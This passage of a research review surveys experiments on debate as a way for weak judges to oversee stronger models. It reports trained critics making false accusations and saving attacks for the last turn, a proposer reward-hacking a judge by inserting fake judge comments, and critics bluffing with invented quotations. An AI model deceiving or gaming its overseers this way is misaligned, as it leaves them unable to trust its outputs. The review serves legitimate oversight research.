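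Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models, mainly GPT-4-Turbo. The models wrote their arguments at the same time in each of three rounds, with 150 words for each argument. To make the debaters more persuasive, the researchers generated 16 versions of every argument and kept the one another model rated most likely to convince a judge.

| Experiment | Debaters | Judges | Debate | Consultancy | No arguments |
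|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | People | People | 72.2% | – | 74.8% |
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% | – |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% | – |
| Khan and colleagues | Models | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues | Models | Models | 76% | 54% | 48% |

The first row isn't comparable with the others, because those judges could read the story themselves. The difference in that row could also be due to chance.

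Khan and colleagues' most encouraging result was that judges became more accurate as debaters were made better at winning, because the models improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. More persuasive consultants, by contrast, made judges less accurate. If the debate result held generally, training models to win debates would help judges reach the truth, which was the hope behind the 2018 proposal.

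*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* gives reasons for caution. It covers nine tasks, with 128 questions from each, and most have no hidden text. Debate beat consultancy, but a consultant that argues for the wrong answer half the time is easy to beat. A harder test compares a weak judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when it just answers the question. Debate helped when the debaters could quote from a hidden text. Without one, the advantage was small or absent, and more persuasive debaters improved accuracy only slightly.

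### What Michael and colleagues say about the OpenAI trials

Michael and colleagues don't treat the lack of obfuscated arguments in their debates as a refutation, and list several ways the OpenAI trials differed. The OpenAI team imposed a recursive structure to save the judge's time, used no evidence from a source text and didn't let the judge take part. It ran small trials on tricky questions to find the limits of very good play, while Michael and colleagues wanted to know whether debate can help with supervision at all. The structured rules did keep judges from taking part, but in 2019 judges questioned the debaters.

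Michael and colleagues also dropped the February rule that judges should decide against any player they caught lying. They asked judges only which answer the question's author had marked as correct, because honest players sometimes misread the story. Judges usually turned against an exposed liar anyway. But in at least one debate the honest player lied on purpose, thinking it would help. In 8% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest player had said something false and been exposed.

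Their scoring rules resemble two of the December 2020 rules, though they don't take them from the OpenAI team. A judge who gave probability *p* to the right answer, after extending the debate *t* times, scored:

log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*

A judge who ends at 80% after two extensions therefore scores −0.42. This is a proper scoring rule with a small penalty for each extension. The penalty is much like a recursion payment, except that it comes out of the judge's score. Michael and colleagues didn't penalize the debaters because a debater who expected to lose would then have had an incentive to lose sooner.

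Each debater scored log₂ of the probability that the judge gave to their own answer, so the game isn't zero-sum. If the judge ends at 50%, both debaters score −1. If the judge ends at 90% for one side, they score about −0.15 and −3.32. A debater who thinks both sides are equally likely to get the 90% expects −1.74, so they would prefer to leave the judge undecided. Two debaters who both thought this way would share an interest in confusing the judge, the kind of overlap Kovařík warned about in 2020.

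### Evasion and ambiguous questions return

Michael and colleagues sorted the mistakes in debates that judges had decided wrongly. In 21% of these debates, a player had failed to respond to the other. In 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side. GPT-4 was worse than people at engaging with its opponent, and about a third of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. The OpenAI team had given up free text partly because debaters repeated the best part of their case.

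Judges also went wrong by stopping too soon. In a third of the wrong decisions, the judge ended the debate after one round, or immediately after changing their mind, so nobody could answer the argument that had persuaded them. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring another round in such cases.

Ambiguity also came back. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* examines 12 wrong verdicts on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater won by choosing a convenient reading. A question-definer could have prevented this, at least in an experiment. The paper lists cross-examination as future work, citing *Writeup*, but that rule wouldn't have helped here because it covers only the debaters' own statements.

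The researchers also examined 12 wrong verdicts on a set of logic puzzles. In 11, the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw. This is a problem for the theory behind recursion, which assumes that a judge will recognise a flaw once the debate reaches it. It is also a reason to try recursion, since the judge might have followed the point if it had been the only thing left to decide.

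Despite an earlier worry about turn order, it made no significant difference whether the models wrote simultaneously or one after the other. But nobody had trained these models to take advantage of the last word.

### A critic that learned to save its attack

In July 2026, a small research team reported on training the debaters, using a format called Propose-Critique-Decide. A proposer solves a competition mathematics problem, a critic comments on the solution, and a weaker model judges whether it is valid. In the longer version, the proposer then replies and the critic speaks last. One model, Qwen3-30B, played both roles and learned from 512 debates per training step, while the judge, Llama 3.1 8B, stayed unchanged.

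The team compared this with two ways of training the proposer alone. One rewarded it for convincing the same judge, and the other rewarded it for correct answers, which should be close to the best that any judge could achieve. With the weak judge, debate's results fell between those of the two alternatives. The team warned against drawing strong conclusions, because it had run each kind of training only once and had spent more effort on the instructions for debate than on those for the comparison.

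The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, including correct ones. In the longer version, it also learned to say at first that the solution appeared correct, then call it wrong in the final message, when the proposer could no longer reply. After the first 50 steps, the judge became much less accurate, mainly because it was rejecting correct solutions.

The proposals nevertheless kept improving, presumably because a correct solution still had a better chance of winning than an incorrect one, even if both usually lost. But one model plays both parts, so the training that improved its mathematics also taught it to make false accusations. This conflicts with the original purpose of debate, which was to make systems honest, though someone who plans to use only the proposals might accept it.

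Propose-Critique-Decide meets none of the OpenAI team's three requirements for symmetry. The players don't move at the same time, only one of them builds a case, and the proposer has no opposing case to attack. The asymmetry had a practical reason. When two models each offered a solution, they often gave essentially the same one, then agreed or argued about trivial details. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge*, gave up a format with two proposers because the debaters had no incentive to engage with each other. Debating a single answer solves this but brings back the advantages of attacking and of speaking last. The OpenAI team had used recursion to force engagement while keeping the two sides equal.

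The July team suggested two repairs:

- **Simultaneous final statements.** This restores the first of the 2019 requirements for the last turn. The critic can no longer tailor its last message to the proposer's. But neither player can answer the other's last message, so a critic can still save a new accusation for it. Under the February 2020 rules, the accusation would have become an objection, and the players could have spent the next round on it.
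- **A large penalty if the proposer can show that a critique is spurious.** This would give the critic something to lose, as the 2020 rules did by making players defend disputed objections with claims of their own. A penalty is simpler, but someone has to decide which critiques are spurious, and here that would be the judge who had just fallen for them.

The team didn't know whether repairs like these would produce a robust format or only subtler failures. The OpenAI team had faced the same uncertainty in 2019, with human players who found each new trick themselves.

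### Google DeepMind's experiment on reward hacking

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result with harder questions and a stronger model. Reward hacking means learning to exploit mistakes in whatever assigns the reward, and RLAIF is training in which another AI model assigns it. The paper doesn't cite the OpenAI trials, so any resemblance to the 2020 rules isn't evidence that it borrowed from them.

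They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which answered about two thirds of the problems correctly on its own. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured the proposer, the proposer received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

| Training | Best accuracy on new problems |
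|---|---|
| Proposer alone, rewarded by the judge | 72.6% |
| Proposer and critic, rewarded by the judge | 74.7% |
| Proposer alone, rewarded for correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last rows. That gain was only two points, but the difference debate made as training continued was more important. Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert fake comments from the judge or the critic, and did so in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. This is an advantage for a task with no answer key, because nobody would know when to stop training.

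The critic wasn't entirely honest here either. It often conceded at first but rarely did by the end, even when it was instructed to confirm correct solutions. It pointed out steps that the proposer really had skipped, but it also complained about the wording of problems, such as when it was unclear whether numbers were real or complex. Complaining that a question was badly specified had been one of the ways to evade an argument in free-text debate. Here, such complaints earned the critic some reward but seldom a majority of the votes.

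The debates turned out to need a length limit, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Without a limit, the critic wrote more and more and soon won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead to hacking the judge by default unless the rules restrict the players. They limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which worked but left the critic too little room to explain a subtle mistake. The OpenAI team's limit of 250 characters had the same drawback.

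They also tested a much weaker judge, which couldn't reason before answering and had to reply in fewer than 50 words. The critic often bluffed, inventing quotations or claiming that the proposer had misread the problem. Letting the proposer reply made the judge more reliable, even though the proposer used the turn to write accusations in capital letters. With this extra turn, the weaker judge was almost as accurate as the normal judge was without it.

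The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, so a critic who exposed a real flaw in the reasoning hadn't necessarily shown that the proposer should lose. The judge might still have to work out the answer alone. In the 2018 theory, a single exposed flaw is supposed to settle the debate, and this is how a weak judge can supervise a stronger system.

### Whether the critic has to learn

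The debate proposal assumes that both sides keep improving against each other. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this assumption in 2026 without training anything. It used best-of-N, which imitates some of the effect of training by generating many answers and keeping the one that scores best.

The researchers used 28 questions on programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. For each question, a model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of every solution and 20 replies to every critique, more than 50,000 pieces of text in all, at about $500 a question. A weaker model scored each exchange. The researchers could then strengthen one player at a time, for example by using the best of 10 solutions from the proposer but only the first attempt from the critic.

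On the programming questions, selecting solutions that pleased the judge made them less accurate. Adding a critic reversed this. Selecting the critic's most damaging critiques made no detectable difference on any of the three kinds of question. Adding a reply helped on programming and puzzles but hurt on proofs, where extra time to think helped more than a debate.

This seems to contradict preliminary experiments at Google DeepMind, where Kenton and colleagues found that critics that didn't learn were no better than no critic, and concluded that the two players had to train together. Both studies may be right. Best-of-N can only select from what the model already writes, so it won't uncover a trick that takes thousands of training steps to develop. Arcadia Alignment suggests that a stronger critic may become useful only after the proposer has learned to fool an ordinary one. Arcadia's study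 also used only 28 questions, so it could have missed a small effect.

If a fixed critic were enough, developers could avoid teaching a model to make spurious attacks, but they would give up the argument that debate keeps working as models get stronger.

### Weak judges on code, logic and mathematics

Elasky and colleagues studied untrained judges. A stronger model solved a problem, and a copy of it agreed or disagreed with the solution and explained why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this setup with a single adviser that proposed an answer and kept defending it.

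The preprint *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports tests of eight combinations of models and subjects, with 119 to 988 questions in each. In five, the critic raised the judge's accuracy by 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points. The largest gains were on visual logic puzzles, with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as the stronger models. In the other three, the gain was at most 1.5 points and could have been chance.

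Debate mainly helped judges reject wrong solutions, because the critic gave them something concrete to check, such as a test case that made a program fail. It didn't help when the judge was about as good as the critic at spotting mistakes, or so weak that it summarised the arguments instead of checking them. Rebuttals added almost nothing. When Qwen3.5-35B judged the larger Qwen3.5-122B on code, for example, the score was 0.833 with rebuttals and 0.846 without, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

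The better judges may not have been reasoning about the arguments either. In one pairing, the judge was correct in about 88% of cases when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. Questions that mislead the critic are probably harder, which explains some of the difference, but Elasky and colleagues still suspect that judges mostly approved whatever the critic said.

A commenter objected that a critic who is free to agree isn't an opponent, and called the set-up a scaffolded grader. That seems fair. The experiment shows that a second opinion from a stronger model helps a weaker one, but not what happens when whoever gives that opinion is trying to win, which was the difficulty in 2019. Elasky and colleagues replied that they planned to train models in both kinds of game.

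### Who still uses recursion

Recursion survives mainly in theoretical work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues kept it in prover-estimator debate, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gives a simpler protocol with stronger guarantees for the same class of problems. Later researchers have mostly taken the problem of obfuscated arguments, rather than the rules, from the OpenAI trials. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite *Debate update* for this problem, and so does *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*.

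Experiments with models are rare. In one, Guan and Hou tried unsuccessfully to train small models under the prover-estimator rules. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) describes a related method in which each critique is itself critiqued. Like debate, it follows one line of argument down instead of solving every part of a problem. But it has no opponents with a stake in the result, and the judge can reject both sides, so the last critique doesn't decide the whole outcome the way the last round did in 2020.

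Kenton and colleagues tested a format loosely related to the explicit-claims rule. They asked a proposer with no critic to write its solution as short numbered steps, and it did worse than one that wrote freely. They suspect that the formatting distracted it from the mathematics. This is only weak evidence about whether numbered steps would help an opponent find a mistake. Arcadia Alignment wants to test formats that reward splitting a problem into simpler claims, but hasn't yet.

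Khan and colleagues make the best case for delaying recursion. They acknowledge that in the original proposal the judge decides only one part of the argument, but reply that judging whole transcripts is already useful. That is true for arguments that fit into 900 words, but recursion was always meant for longer ones.

### How reliable a judge has to be

Researchers also disagree about what a debate experiment should measure. In 2025, Barnes argued that experiments should use informed, well-trained human judges who engage deeply with each debate, and test whether those judges get the right answer with very high reliability. She was less keen on showing a statistically significant improvement over a baseline, because that takes many debates, which limits the resources for each one and tends to make them shallow.

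An experimenter needs about 7,000 independent judgments in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one between 72.6% and 74.7%. Collecting that many is feasible with models but not with people who spend an hour on each debate.

Irving agreed, and said that the high standard had set the OpenAI trials apart from some later work. He thought later experiments had been too weak in various ways to detect obfuscated arguments. If so, the absence of such arguments from the story debates is not very reassuring.

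*Empirical Progress on Debate* takes the opposing view that one has to test debate against a baseline to know that it is working. The OpenAI trials had no baseline, so they can't show how much the opponent contributed. A baseline also shows the direction of change. Khan and colleagues could report that stronger debaters helped judges and stronger consultants misled them, which a pass mark of 90% wouldn't have revealed.

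Even the good results fall short of the OpenAI team's standard, though. Judges were right in 84% of Michael and colleagues' human debates and 88% of Khan and colleagues' debates between models, so dishonest debaters still won about one in six and one in eight, respectively. The better half of Michael and colleagues' judges reached 90%, which suggests that Barnes was right to care about who judges. Khan and colleagues reached 94% by excluding verdicts in which the judge was less than 75% confident, but that left a third of the questions unanswered.

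The two approaches could be combined by using both a baseline and a high bar on questions hard enough to justify the effort. One participant in the 2025 discussion suggested asking whether a textbook uses a certain theorem to prove another. Only the debaters can see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater can offer a different valid proof, so checking each step doesn't settle the question, and both sides have to argue about which proof a textbook would naturally choose. Irving said he hoped to see more debates between humans, along with sets of questions designed to bring out obfuscated arguments.
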